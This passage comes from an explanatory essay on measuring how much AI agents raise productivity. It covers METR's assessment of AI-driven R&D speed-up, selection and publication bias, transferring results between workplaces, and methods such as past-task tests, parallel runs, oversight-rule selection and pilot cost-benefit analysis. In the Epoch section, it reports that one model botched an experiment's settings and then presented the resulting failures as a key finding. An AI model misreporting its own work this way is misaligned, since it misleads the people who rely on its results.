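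METR could not compare Anthropic with an otherwise identical company that didn't use AI. It could rule out faster growth in computing power as the reason Anthropic's models were improving faster, but it had to rely on judgement to estimate how much of the speed-up was due to AI, and guessed about 80%. On a simple reading, this means Anthropic would have been improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before even without AI's help. METR describes the 80% as substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's own researchers didn't agree on the share.

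Employees' impressions were again much higher. In informal Slack polls, they said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. That figure needn't match the 2, which refers to the progress of the company's models. An experiment that takes an hour to set up instead of two days may still have to wait for a training run, and may still fail.

Most readers can't check the conclusions of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The report states that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and that it removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose where they depended on redacted material. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers", which is plausible,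 since competitors would value details of how a company speeds up its research. But readers still have to trust METR's judgement, which METR itself said was not ideal.

The company's control also affects how it describes its own results. In August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, in the private version of the same report Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. Anthropic also thought its estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, so the public statement was defensible. But METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private figures and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) explains that METR could make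 this comparison because Anthropic had shared the private version.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the arrangement as a way to be publicly accountable without publishing information that is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. It says evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate. Few companies that use agents but don't build them have a comparable arrangement, and most have less reason to want one. A bank gains little by announcing that its agent saves no time, and a supplier gains even less.

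Suppose ten companies run the same trial of an agent whose true effect is a 5% gain. By chance, they measure −5%, −1%, 2%, 4%, 5%, 5%, 6%, 8%, 11% and 15%, which average 5%. If only the companies that measured more than 5% let researchers publish, the published average is 10%, twice the true effect, even if every published trial is sound.

Researchers can reduce this bias by getting a company to agree, before anyone sees the results, to let them publish whatever they find. They can also ask for the right to disclose what the company has removed, as METR did. Such terms make it harder to find willing companies, which adds to the time and cost of a study.

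## Why results differ between workplaces and what carries over

There are good reasons to doubt that a sound study of an agent at one company tells a manager much about another. A field study describes one firm, one tool and one year, and the tool may no longer be available by the time the study appears. Field studies also disagree. METR's early-2025 trial found that AI slowed programmers down, while He and colleagues attribute a large rise in pull requests to it. By contrast, a benchmark such as GDPval covers 44 occupations, and anyone can rerun it on a new model and compare the scores. The case for deployment evidence therefore has to explain why a few scattered local results should count for more than a general test of the model on sale today.

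### Working somewhere and working here

A good field study can show that an agent caused a change in the workplace where researchers studied it, but the study alone can't show whether the agent would cause a similar change in another company. A benchmark can't show either of these things, because it doesn't measure any workplace.

To predict an agent's effect on a company from a benchmark score, a manager has to guess the other factors in the earlier worked example, such as how many staff will use the agent. This is true even though benchmarks look more general than field studies because their tasks come from many fields. A field study's result already includes those factors for one workplace. The manager still has to judge how their own workplace differs, which is hard but involves less guesswork.

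The philosopher Nancy Cartwright warns against treating that judgement as a formality. Her *Will This Policy Work for You?* (2012) separates three claims that people often merge: "It works somewhere", "It works in general" and "It will work for us". Randomised trials are especially good evidence for only the first.

Cartwright's main example is a nutrition project in Tamil Nadu, India, which combined feeding and health care with lessons for pregnant women on how to nourish their children. Malnutrition fell, and World Bank evaluators credited half to three-quarters of the fall to this and other nutrition programmes in the area. Bangladesh then modelled a project on it. After six years, Save the Children found that caregivers in the project areas knew more about caring for children, but malnutrition was as common there as in areas without the project. Something needed to turn that knowledge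 into better-fed children was missing. For instance, a mother can act on such a lesson only if she has a say in what the household buys and who eats it.

### What makes the studies hard to compare

Studies of AI at work differ in at least six ways that can change the result:

- The agent may be a different version. A new model or a new harness can change both what it can do and how much checking it needs.
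- The alternative may differ. Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026), in *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, found that the effects of coding agents varied between projects in a way that suggests diminishing returns to AI assistance. A firm whose programmers already use an AI code editor should therefore expect less from an agent than a firm that starts with nothing.
- The users may have different skills, or have chosen to take part.
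- Researchers may count different outcomes, or measure the same one differently. Even within one company, Verì could not fully compare how often teams used AI, because the top of the scale meant "most working days" on ten questionnaires and something like several times a day on the eleventh.
- Some studies stop sooner. At He and colleagues' company, the gain kept growing for months after a developer started using AI, so a one-month study would have missed most of it.
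- People may have different incentives. Programmers whose employer counts pull requests have a reason to submit more of them.

The table sets out these differences for four studies.

| | Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond | Becker and colleagues | Chen and Stratton | He and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | Assistant that suggests replies | AI code editor | Coding agents | Cursor and Claude Code |
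| Alternative | Colleagues still waiting for access | Same developers, AI forbidden | Firms that adopted later or never | Same developers before AI, and colleagues in the same months |
| Users | 5,172 support workers | 16 experienced programmers | Staff of 718 firms | 802 developers at one firm |
| Outcome | Issues resolved per hour | Time per task | Pull requests and resolved issues | Pull requests per developer |
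| Period | Mainly 2020–2021 | Early 2025 | 2021–2026 | 2024–2026 |
| Incentive | Ordinary job | $150 an hour | Ordinary job | Company target to double pull requests |
| Main result | +15% | 19% longer | +23% pull requests, no significant gain in issues | +46% |

An average of the four results would not describe any particular tool, group of workers or outcome. The disagreement between the results is also weaker evidence against field studies than it first appears, because a tool can slow down 16 experts on code they know well and still help a company's developers submit more changes a year later.

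Results can vary widely even among studies of the same kind of programme. Vivalt (2020), in *How Much Can We Generalize From Impact Evaluations?*, compared evaluations of 20 types of development programme, such as school meals and small loans. *Generalisability*, a chapter of an online guide to trial design, summarises the results from 635 papers. Someone who uses one study to predict whether a similar study elsewhere will find a positive or negative effect will be right 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A naive prediction of the effect's size is likely to be wrong by about 249%.

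Results carry over to new settings much better for some programmes than for others. In slides on an earlier version of the work, Vivalt (2019) reported that predictions of the direction of an effect were right at least 90% of the time for only a few combinations of programme and outcome, including bed nets against malaria and text-message reminders to improve attendance. For small loans, predictions were barely better than a coin toss for most outcomes. Chance differences between samples explained only 9% of the variation in results, so larger studies would not have removed much of it.

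A likely reason is that a bed net keeps out mosquitoes in much the same way everywhere, while a loan helps only if the borrower has a worthwhile use for it. If agents follow the same pattern, the time they save on a narrow task should carry over to other workplaces better than their effect on a company's revenue, which depends on many more local conditions.

There is some direct evidence that the setting matters for agents. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) found that differences between public software projects accounted for about two-fifths of the variation in how long agents' pull requests took to resolve. The variance between projects was 1.76 times as large for agents' pull requests as for people's in the same projects. Resolution time is only one part of productivity, but the finding suggests that results from one project are an even poorer guide to the next when an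 agent does the work.

### Adjusting for a different mix of workers

If an agent helps some groups more than others, a manager can do better than copying a study's average. The method is to take the effect on each group from the study and weight it by that group's share of the new workplace:

effect in the new place = sum over groups of (effect on the group in the study × the group's share in the new place)

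Suppose a study finds that novices gain 30% and experts gain nothing. At a site where 60% of staff are novices, the expected gain is 0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 0%, or 18%. At a site with 20% novices, it is 6%. If half the staff in the study were novices, the average gain in the study would be 15%, and a manager who applied that average to the site with 20% novices would overestimate the gain by a factor of 2.5.

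The shares used to weight novices' and experts' gains should match the quantity the manager wants to predict. If an agent raises novices' output by 30% and leaves experts' output unchanged, the average gain per worker at a site with 60 novices and 40 experts is 18%. But if each novice handled 10 cases a day before the agent was introduced and each expert handled 15, each group contributed 600 cases, so the site's total output rises by only 15%.

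Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, examine when a result holds for people, places or times outside the study. An effect is transportable if researchers can justifiably apply it from an experiment to a new population that they can only observe. In the paper's example, a trial in Los Angeles measures a treatment's effect on each age group. New York's population is older, so a researcher reweights the results by New York's ages. That works if people of the same age respond the same way in both cities, which the Los Angeles trial can't show.

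The assumption is more likely to fail if researchers group people by something that only correlates with what matters. Pearl and Bareinboim suppose that the researchers recorded language skills instead of age. The Los Angeles average needs adjusting if language skills differ because New Yorkers are older, but not if the two cities have the same mix of ages and New Yorkers simply learn the language younger. The recorded data look the same in both cases, so a researcher has to know why the cities differ to decide whether to adjust.

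A company that relies on length of service could overestimate how much an agent will help. Suppose the agent helps only inexperienced people, but a study records only how long each person has been with the firm. At the firm in the study, the newcomers are all fresh graduates, and they gain 30%. Another firm also has 60% newcomers, but two-thirds of them have spent years in the same job elsewhere. Applying the 30% gain to all of its newcomers gives a predicted gain of 18% across the staff. The actual gain is 6%, because only 20% of the staff are inexperienced.

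Another mistake is to group people by something the agent changes, such as how heavily they use it. A company that has no agent yet has no heavy users, so it would have to estimate what share of its staff would become heavy users, which depends on training, permissions and everything else that affects adoption.

Even experience may be the wrong factor to weight by. Novices gained most in the customer-support study, but He and colleagues found no significant difference in gains between junior and senior staff. The age of the code mattered much more, with larger gains in software projects created since 2022 and almost none in the oldest ones. If a software company with mostly fifteen-year-old code adjusted this result only for its share of junior programmers, it would correct for a difference that may not exist and overlook the age of its code.

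### Conditions that nobody recorded

Suppose the two sites in the earlier example both have 60% novices, and the formula predicts that each will gain 18%. In the office where the study took place, reviewers had time to spare, so every extra case the novices prepared went out to a customer. In the new office, reviewers are already busy and can handle only 5% more cases, so the office finishes only 5% more even though its staff prepare 18% more.

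The study's figure for novices came from people who had reviewers nearby with time to spare. Further analysis of the data could not have revealed that the figure depended on this, because every novice in the study had the same reviewers. To learn that review capacity is a moderator, a feature that changes the size of an effect, researchers would need to study offices with and without spare capacity, and think to record it. They could then estimate the gain for novices in each kind of office and apply the estimate that matches a given workplace.

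Cartwright calls such conditions "support factors". In a simplified version of Cartwright's equation, a result Y depends on a policy X like this:

Y = a + b × X + W

Here a is the starting level and W is the contribution of other causes. The term b stands for everything the policy needs in order to work, known as its support factors. It differs from person to person, so it is not a fixed strength of the policy. A trial measures the average of b among the people in it. Barring coincidence, that average carries over to a new place only if the same combinations of support factors are equally common there.

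Whether an agent helps a team can depend on a combination of conditions, and knowing how common each condition is doesn't show how often they occur together. Suppose an agent helps only teams that have both a login to the payment system and a written refund policy. If half of a company's teams have the login and half have the policy, the share with both could be anything from none to half, so the agent might help nobody. A manager would need to check both conditions for each team.

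Cartwright's *Knowing what we are talking about* (2013) gives two requirements for a result from one place to count as evidence in another. The policy must be able to play the same causal role in both places, and at least some people in the second place must have the complete set of support factors. If both requirements hold for an AI agent, there is reason to expect it to help somebody there. How much it helps overall depends on how many people have the full set.

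Few studies of coding agents record anything like a support factor, but *A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026) does. It covers 441 software projects, some of which have files that set out coding standards and instructions for AI tools. Agents increased commits by 28% to 38% whether or not a team had such files. But among projects where an agent was the first AI tool, code complexity rose by 53% without the files and by 27% with them. Warnings from automatic code checks also rose 1.7 times as much without the files.

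A team with no written standards could therefore expect roughly the study's increase in speed but more trouble later. Adding the files might not prevent that trouble, because teams that write them may be more disciplined in general or use better models. The paper presents its findings as hypotheses for this reason.

Pearl and Bareinboim offer a way to make assumptions about these differences explicit. A researcher draws a diagram of what affects what and marks every point where the two workplaces might differ. Leaving a point unmarked means claiming that the workplaces are alike in that respect, and others can challenge that claim. If the researcher has to mark everything, nothing from the study carries over. Pearl and Bareinboim observe that researchers usually do the opposite, and "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private". A long list of limitations at the end of a paper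 looks careful, but a manager can't tell from it which ones matter. A short statement that the result should hold wherever reviewers have spare time would be more useful, even though it is easier to attack.

### Which workplaces end up in studies

Organisations decide whether to take part in studies, so researchers can't choose workplaces at random. If the organisations that agree also tend to gain more, the average gain across studies will be too high, however many studies there are. With random selection, more studies would help because local peculiarities would tend to average out.

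The clearest evidence comes from outside AI, from letters that the company Opower sends to households. Each letter compares the household's electricity use with its neighbours' and suggests ways to save. *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation* (Allcott, 2015) compares 111 randomised trials of these letters, covering 8.6 million households. Results should carry over more easily here than for most programmes, because the letters were much the same everywhere.

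The letters cut electricity use by an average of 1.7% at the first ten sites and 1.26% at the next 101. Allcott tried to predict the second figure from the first ten sites, using detailed records on half a million households and two methods of adjusting for differences between households. The predictions were 0.41 and 0.66 percentage points too high. Errors of that size would overstate the first-year savings from a national programme by $560 million to $920 million.

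The larger error shows how an adjustment can make a prediction worse. Homes with electric heating saved about one percentage point more than others and were three times as common at the later sites, so the adjustment raised the forecast. But savings at those sites were lower, because differences that the household records didn't capture outweighed the effect of heating. Across individual sites, the predictions had no correlation with the results.

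This did not require any manipulation. Electricity companies in environmentally minded areas were more eager to adopt the programme, and their customers responded more strongly to it. Companies often started with the households that used the most electricity, which had the most to save, before expanding to others. Investor-owned companies tended to wait for early results, and the letters had less effect on their customers.

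Hospitals give a starker example of selection by ability. Allcott describes two large trials of an operation on the artery in the neck. The trials accepted only experienced surgeons and hospitals with low death rates. After they found the operation fairly effective, its use nearly doubled. Death rates were significantly higher at hospitals outside the trials, where some patients might have been better off with drugs.

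Both kinds of selection can affect AI studies. To be studied, a company has to want the agent, have systems the agent can use, keep records good enough for researchers and be willing to share them. The company studied by He and colleagues met all of these conditions. Chen and Stratton's firms are more varied, but all of them already tracked their engineers' work with software from Jellyfish. Firms keen on AI also use it very differently from ordinary ones. According to OpenAI's *From assistance to execution* (2026), firms in the top 10% by AI usage generate 8.3 times as much AI output per active user as typical firms.

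Suppose one firm in ten is willing and well prepared, and gains 10% from an agent, while the other nine gain 4%. The average gain is 4.6%. If researchers run twenty trials, all at willing firms, they will get a precise estimate of about 10%. Each new trial will seem to confirm the others, but none will bring the estimate closer to 4.6%.

Selection can also make published results understate what other workplaces would gain. Allcott points out that an innovative organisation may already run many effective programmes, so one more adds little. A firm that has already automated its routine work with ordinary software might gain less from an agent than a disorganised competitor would. Among individuals, METR's later trial probably lost the developers with the most to gain, because they refused to work without AI. A manager therefore can't correct for selection by subtracting a standard percentage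 from every published result.

Researchers could reduce the problem by drawing workplaces at random from a list, but the workplaces would still have to agree. Researchers evaluating job training in America hoped to do this, but only 16 of the 200 sites they approached took part. It is more realistic to seek out firms that differ in the conditions most likely to matter, such as review capacity and the age of their systems, and to report how many firms declined.

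Allcott's results also strongly support field experiments. Allcott separately estimated savings at the first ten sites from changes in electricity use over time, without using the control groups, and these estimates were substantially wrong. Trials at other sites predicted the effect at a given site more accurately than these estimates from the site itself. If the same is true of agents, a manager may learn more from a good trial at another company than from their own before-and-after figures, even though the companies differ.

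### After the model has been replaced

A published study describes an earlier time as well as a different workplace. The customer-support study appeared in 2025, about four years after most of the workers got the assistant. The results of the Procter & Gamble workshop appeared in a journal about two years after it took place. In its 2026 survey report, METR noted that, apart from its own trials, the most relevant experiments mostly took place in 2024 or earlier.

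Effects can change a great deal within a year. The developers who returned for METR's second trial went from a slowdown to an apparent speed-up within months, although METR considers the later result unreliable. In METR's survey, the median respondent thought AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable a year later.

The best argument for benchmarks is that their results can be available when a model is released. Anthropic could include a Remote Labor Index score in its announcement of Claude Fable 5.2, when no field study of the model could yet exist. A current test is a better guide to what an agent can do than a field study of a model that is no longer sold. But benchmarks also go out of date. OpenAI's recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro, for example, was short-lived.

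Defenders of field studies reply that these studies measure more than the model. Review, incentives and approval rules also determine how much an agent adds, and these may change more slowly than models do. An old study could therefore remain a good guide to the workplace even after its estimate of the agent's speed is out of date.

The best evidence for this comes from Demirer and colleagues' separate estimates for each generation of coding tools. Autocomplete alone raised commits by 36% and releases by 10%, compared with 180% and 30% for all three generations together. Although the tools had improved greatly, the gain in releases fell from about 28% of the gain in commits to about 17%. People's work at the later stages seems to have limited the gain in releases throughout.

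The relationship between the stages stayed stable here, but the percentages changed. The formula that Demirer and colleagues use for bottlenecks predicts such a fall even if nothing about the workplace changes. With their elasticity of 0.25 and an assumed weight of one half, a 36% gain at one stage becomes 13% at the next, while a 180% gain becomes only 24%. A manager who applied the 28% from the autocomplete era to today's agents would expect too much, and one who used the formula would come closer.

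*A Few Pages of Markdown* provides a smaller piece of evidence that a team's arrangements can stay the same while the models are replaced. It found that teams never changed 73.8% of the files they had written to configure their AI tools. But these files are not approval rules or pay schemes, and some may be unchanged only because they are new or the team stopped working on the project.

The company studied by He and colleagues provides evidence on both sides. Its developers' gains did not differ measurably between three generations of models, as one would expect if something other than the model was holding them back. The test is weak, however, because the records don't show which model each developer used. The company also changed its reviewing quickly, and automated review overtook human review within months of the order to double output. Permissions may also change fast, judging by the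 swing between VentureBeat's two surveys.

There is therefore fairly good evidence that people's work keeps limiting the gains as models improve. The evidence that organisations are slow to change their rules is much weaker. Many probably are, but a determined organisation can change its rules within a few model releases. In *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, Eastwood also reports that researchers expect AI itself to relieve some of the bottlenecks as it improves.

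A reader can still use an old study by replacing its outdated figures. Suppose the earlier example of a ten-day software change came from a 2025 study, in which an agent cut coding from four days to two and the rest of the work still took six. If tests suggest that a new agent would cut coding to 0.8 days, the estimated total becomes 6.8 days. A company that has since cut review from two days to half a day should expect 5.3 days. It can easily find its own review time in its records.

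## What can be learned before a wide rollout

A company can look up its review times in its records, but not how often a new agent would handle its refunds correctly or whether staff would use it. It can investigate both before buying the agent for everyone. It can test the agent on old work, put it in a simulated office, or run a trial with people on one set task. It can also run the agent alongside staff without acting on its output, or give it to a randomly chosen part of the workforce. Each of these methods includes more of the real workplace than the one before, and usually costs more. The company can stop as soon as a result settles its decision.

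### The organisation's own past tasks

Epoch AI tests models on its own regular work, and none of the six in the November 2026 round met its standard for employees. Hong reports that the six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two leaders on Epoch's general index of AI capability. Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174 points on that index, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

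In an earlier issue of *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe how Epoch set up the October round. The round had 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and the design of research projects. Each model got about as much context as a new employee would, with its own workspace and Google account. Each model had one attempt per task and no human help.

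Epoch scores the results with a rubric that lists the points on which it would judge an employee's work. A score of 100% means that Epoch could safely automate the task. In October the top scorers, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Epoch would have rejected or sent back all of their work if an employee had submitted it.

The 65% doesn't measure the share of work saved, partly because the models may have met the easier items. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. If a person would need ten hours to do such an experiment themselves, spotting the mistake within an hour and fixing it in four more would save them five hours. They might save nothing if they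 noticed it only after writing up the finding.

Other organisations can infer from Epoch's results that a model at the top of a general index may still need supervision. They can also expect more trouble with tasks that call for judgement than with well-defined ones such as coding and data analysis. Similarly, METR's staff asked models to design new AI evaluations and considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But METR and Epoch are both research organisations, so their results are a poor guide to how an agent would handle invoices.

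Epoch may still gain from AI, since the test measures only whether a model can replace an employee on a task. Epoch also dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Dropping tasks that models have mastered keeps the test useful for tracking progress, but it makes the average understate how much of Epoch's work AI can do.

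A company that copies the method should draw its tasks at random from recent records, because staff who are asked for examples will probably remember the interesting cases. It should also mix employees' work with the agent's and hide who did what. Maintainers in METR's code review rejected nearly a third of the human work, so a company that assumes its staff always meet the standard will judge an agent too harshly.

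Most of the cost is staff time. At $26.54 per task, the earlier figure for Fable 5.2, running six models on 11 tasks would cost about $1,750. Staff time would add about $9,200 if staff cost $60 an hour and need a day to prepare each task and an hour to grade each result.

Past tasks are finished, however. The agent sees the file as somebody assembled it, and no customer changes their mind halfway through.

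### Simulated users and systems

A company can add some of that movement by giving the agent copies of its business systems and using software to simulate customers and colleagues. It can then include rare or dangerous cases, such as a forged approval, without risking money. It can also log every action, as Sadon and colleagues did.

ORGWorld, a benchmark of this kind, puts agents through simulated nine-hour workdays in which their duties change and they must follow the organisation's rules. Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, while 13 of the 18 models stayed below 20%, according to EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026). Long tests expose small weaknesses because an agent that gets each of 20 duties right 98% of the time will get all 20 right on only 67% of days.

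A simulated customer complains only in ways its designers thought of, and simulated colleagues don't resent the agent or forget to answer it. Simulations also take work to build. If two engineers at $80 an hour need six weeks, the work would cost $38,400. The company can then test each new model for little more than the cost of running it, so the expense makes most sense for a company that expects to change models often.

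### People on a fixed task

Neither method so far includes the people who will use the agent. A controlled trial on a fixed task does. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), every participant worked on the same problem, which was to make a script for fine-tuning a model (training it further on new data) run faster. METR randomly assigned participants to Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of active working time. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight:

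speed-up = 8 ÷ 4.4 ≈ 1.8

Every participant has an AI model and works on the same task, so the trial doesn't lose the keen AI users and time-consuming tasks that were missing from METR's previous trial. It also measures everyone's success in the same way, by the script's running time.

But the comparison no longer includes work without AI. If Opus 4.6 doubles people's speed on this task, Fable 5's 1.8-fold speedup over Opus 4.6 means they work 3.6 times as fast as they would without AI. If Opus 4.6 halves their speed, the same 1.8-fold speedup leaves them slightly slower than they would be without AI. This hardly matters to a company that already uses the older model and is considering an upgrade, because it would otherwise keep using the older model. A company deciding whether to use AI at all needs a comparison group working without AI.

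A speed-up of 1.8 also doesn't mean a result 1.8 times as good. Suppose people with the older model cut a script's running time from 60 minutes to 20 in eight hours. People with the newer model might reach 20 minutes in 4.4 hours, a speed-up of 1.8, but then get no lower than 18. A company that gives everyone the full eight hours would get a script that takes only 10% less time to run.

METR describes the trial as a pilot of the method and published it as a research note, which gets less review than its full research posts. The trial covers a single task with an easily measured outcome. METR chose the task, so nobody had to decide whether it was worth doing.

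A company can estimate the cost of its own trial with the earlier rule of thumb for sample sizes. If the time people need varies by 50% of the average, detecting a 45% fall, from 8 hours to 4.4, takes about 20 people in each group. At $150 an hour, the rate in METR's first trial, employing those 40 people for eight hours each would cost $48,000. Detecting a 20% fall would take 200 people in total and cost $240,000.

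### Running the agent beside staff

In a parallel run, the agent receives the same live cases as the staff, who work as usual and don't see its output. The company then compares the agent's output with the staff's work. This tests the agent on the current mix of cases, including their missing attachments and contradictory records, without its mistakes harming anyone.

Suppose an agent and the staff of an online shop both decide 2,000 refund requests, and they disagree on 160. A senior employee reviews those 160 and finds that the agent was right in 60 and the staff in 100, so the agent made at least 100 errors and the staff at least 60. Both may also have made the same mistake in some of the other 1,840 cases, so the senior employee checks 200 of them and finds two wrong. That suggests about 18 shared errors, giving an estimated error rate of 5.9% for the agent and 3.9% for the staff.

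At ten minutes a case, the senior employee spends 60 hours on this, which costs $3,600 at $60 an hour. The agent costs 50 cents a case, bringing the total for the comparison to $4,600. The shop also has to give the agent read-only access to its systems, but it would need most of that connection anyway.

Rare errors are harder to rule out. If an agent makes no serious errors in n representative cases, its rate of serious errors could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. For 2,000 cases, that upper limit is 0.15%, or about 75 serious errors in a year with 50,000 refunds.

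The agent takes no action, so the company can't observe what its actions would have led to. If the agent would have asked a customer for a photograph, nobody knows what the customer would have sent. The staff also save no time, and the company learns nothing about how carefully they would check the agent's work.

### Choosing how much to check

Once an organisation has the agent's answers to cases with known outcomes, it can use them to choose a review rule. Scale AI researchers and their collaborators published a procedure for this in September 2026, called READY (Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment). Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, treat the agent and the people who oversee it as one system. From a set of possible oversight rules, the procedure selects the rule π that

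minimises C(π), subject to R(π) ≥ Y

C is the expected cost per case, including the costs of the agent and human oversight. R is the share of cases that the combined system completes successfully, and Y is the organisation's target for that share. The organisation can add a limit on severe losses, because one wrong refund of $10,000 may be worse than a thousand wrong refunds of $10.

The procedure has three phases:

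1. The agent works through representative cases. The organisation records what it did and scores each case by the workflow's own definition of success, which can include following the correct procedure as well as reaching the right answer.
2. The organisation estimates what each oversight rule would have achieved and cost on these cases, and chooses the cheapest that meets the target.
3. It fixes that rule and tests it on held-out cases, meaning cases that played no part in the choice. The agent qualifies only if these results support the target statistically.

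Without the third phase, the organisation could easily choose a rule that did well by luck, since the rule that does best out of many on one set of cases will often do worse on the next. The number of held-out cases also matters. If a system succeeds on 76% of 300 cases, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 71% to 81%.

Chatrath and colleagues tried the procedure on 16 agent systems and 750 cases from clinical audits, which check past care against medical standards. In one type of case, the agent must judge whether a patient in intensive care developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The agent searches the patient's record, applies the standard and gives a verdict with a confidence level. The oversight rule then determines whether to accept the verdict or send it to a clinician.

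Working alone, GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. For the models to qualify at a target of 76%, humans had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases and 29.6% of Sonnet 5's. In a hospital with 1,000 audits, clinicians would have to review 96 more cases with GPT-5.4, despite its slightly higher score. At 20 minutes each, the extra reviews would take 32 hours.

Two agents with equal accuracy can lead to different results after human review if one is better at signalling its doubtful answers. Suppose each agent gets 20 of 100 cases wrong, and a clinician reviews the 25 cases in which that agent was least confident and corrects any errors. If those 25 include 16 of one agent's errors, 96 cases end up right. If the other agent's confidence is no better than chance at identifying errors, its 25 include about five, and about 85 cases end up right.

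The exact review shares call for some caution, because a clinician who never made mistakes could raise either model to 76% by reviewing about 12% of its cases at random. The reported shares are much higher, possibly because they include a margin for chance, allow for reviewers' mistakes or reflect stricter requirements than a correct verdict. Another organisation should therefore use the procedure to find its own percentages. A target of 76% would also be far too low for many uses, and a higher target would require more review.

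When people intervene only after the agent has finished, an organisation can compare oversight rules by replaying saved runs, which costs almost nothing. It still has to establish the right answer for each case. If an expert at $100 an hour needs 20 minutes per case, 750 cases cost $25,000. When a person can interrupt and redirect the agent midway, the organisation has to run the agent under each rule, or simulate doing so, because the intervention changes what the agent does next.

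READY can establish that an agent is reliable enough with a certain amount of checking and what the agent costs to run, but not how much more work the organisation would finish with it.

### A randomised pilot

An organisation can run a pilot in which it gives the agent to randomly chosen staff or teams, lets everyone work normally, and compares the finished work of those with and without the agent. A pilot includes things the earlier methods leave out, such as staff who ignore the agent, colleagues who have to read its long emails and managers who don't trust it.

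Pilots often begin with an organisation's own staff. Teams interviewed by Pan and colleagues said they deployed agents internally first because errors there do less harm and employees can watch the agent more closely. This is sensible, but employees know the company's jargon and will forgive an odd answer, so their experience is weak evidence of how well the agent will work for customers. Even within the company, a manager may need to reweight the results if the pilot group's share of novices differs markedly from that of the wider workforce.

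A small pilot can also miss a bottleneck that appears only when everyone has the agent. In the office described earlier, an agent raises output by 18%, but reviewers can handle only 5% more cases. If a tenth of the staff get the agent in a pilot, the office's total output rises by 1.8%, which the reviewers can handle. The pilot then shows the full 18% gain, although a wide rollout would deliver only 5%. Randomising whole teams that have their own reviewers avoids this error but requires many more people.

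In Pan and colleagues' survey, 83% of practitioners who had compared their agent with an alternative preferred the agent, but that figure leaves out organisations that made the same comparison and then abandoned their agent.

### When a field trial is worth its price

A pilot is worth paying for if it could change the decision and the decision matters enough. Suppose a company with 1,000 support workers buys extra help from an outside firm, and each 1% rise in its own staff's output saves $500,000 a year. An agent would cost $3 million a year in total, so it would break even if it raised output by 6%. For simplicity, assume the true gain is either 10%, which would leave the company $2 million a year better off, or 2%, which would leave it $2 million a year worse off.

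The agent scored 70% on the company's past tasks. No formula turns that score into a gain in output, so the managers combine it with results from similar companies and put the chance of the 10% gain at 60%. If they roll out the agent at once, the expected result is

0.6 × $2 million − 0.4 × $2 million = $0.4 million

Now suppose they first run a three-month pilot with 100 workers, give the agent to half of them, and roll it out only if the measured gain is above the break-even level of 6%. After adjustment for past results, workers' output has a standard deviation of 20%. The standard error of the measured gain, its typical chance error, is 20% × √(2/50), or 4 percentage points. Both possible gains are one standard error from the break-even level, so the pilot has a 16% chance of leading to the wrong decision.

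With the pilot, there is a 50.5% chance that the agent is good and the company adopts it, and a 6.3% chance that it is bad and the company adopts it anyway. The expected result is $0.88 million a year. If the company plans to reconsider after a year because better agents will have arrived, the pilot leaves nine months of use, with an expected benefit of $0.66 million. The pilot is therefore worth up to $0.26 million more than an immediate rollout. The figures in the table are based on a pilot that costs $60,000 to set up plus $500 per worker, and exclude gains and losses during the pilot.

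| Workers in the pilot | Chance of a wrong decision | Value of the pilot | Cost | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 31% | $32,000 | $72,000 | −$40,000 |
| 100 | 16% | $262,000 | $110,000 | $152,000 |
| 400 | 2% | $466,000 | $260,000 | $206,000 |

The smallest pilot is worse than none because its result is too unreliable to justify the delay and expense. Many companies would probably choose a pilot of about that size because it looks cautious.

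The test score affects the choice by changing how likely the managers think the larger gain is. With the figures above, the 100-worker pilot is worth its cost if they put that chance between about 23% and 66%. If a better score had raised their estimate to 90%, a disappointing pilot would have lowered it only to 63%, and the company should still have gone ahead. The pilot would then have cost $110,000 and three months' benefit without affecting the decision.

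A pilot's value also depends on the size of the possible loss. A company with 50 workers and the same costs per worker could lose only a twentieth as much. Even a perfectly accurate pilot would be worth only $25,000 to it, less than the pilot would cost to set up. It would do better to run a cheap test on past tasks and look for a good study from a similar workplace.

If managers are fairly confident in the agent and the supplier lets them cancel, they can avoid most of the delay by giving the agent to everyone except a random 100 workers. Comparing 900 workers with 100 gives a standard error of about 2 points, half that of the 100-worker pilot. But if the agent turns out to be bad, the company loses roughly half a million dollars in the first three months, so this approach is unsuitable for an agent whose mistakes could do lasting harm.

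### When a trial isn't needed

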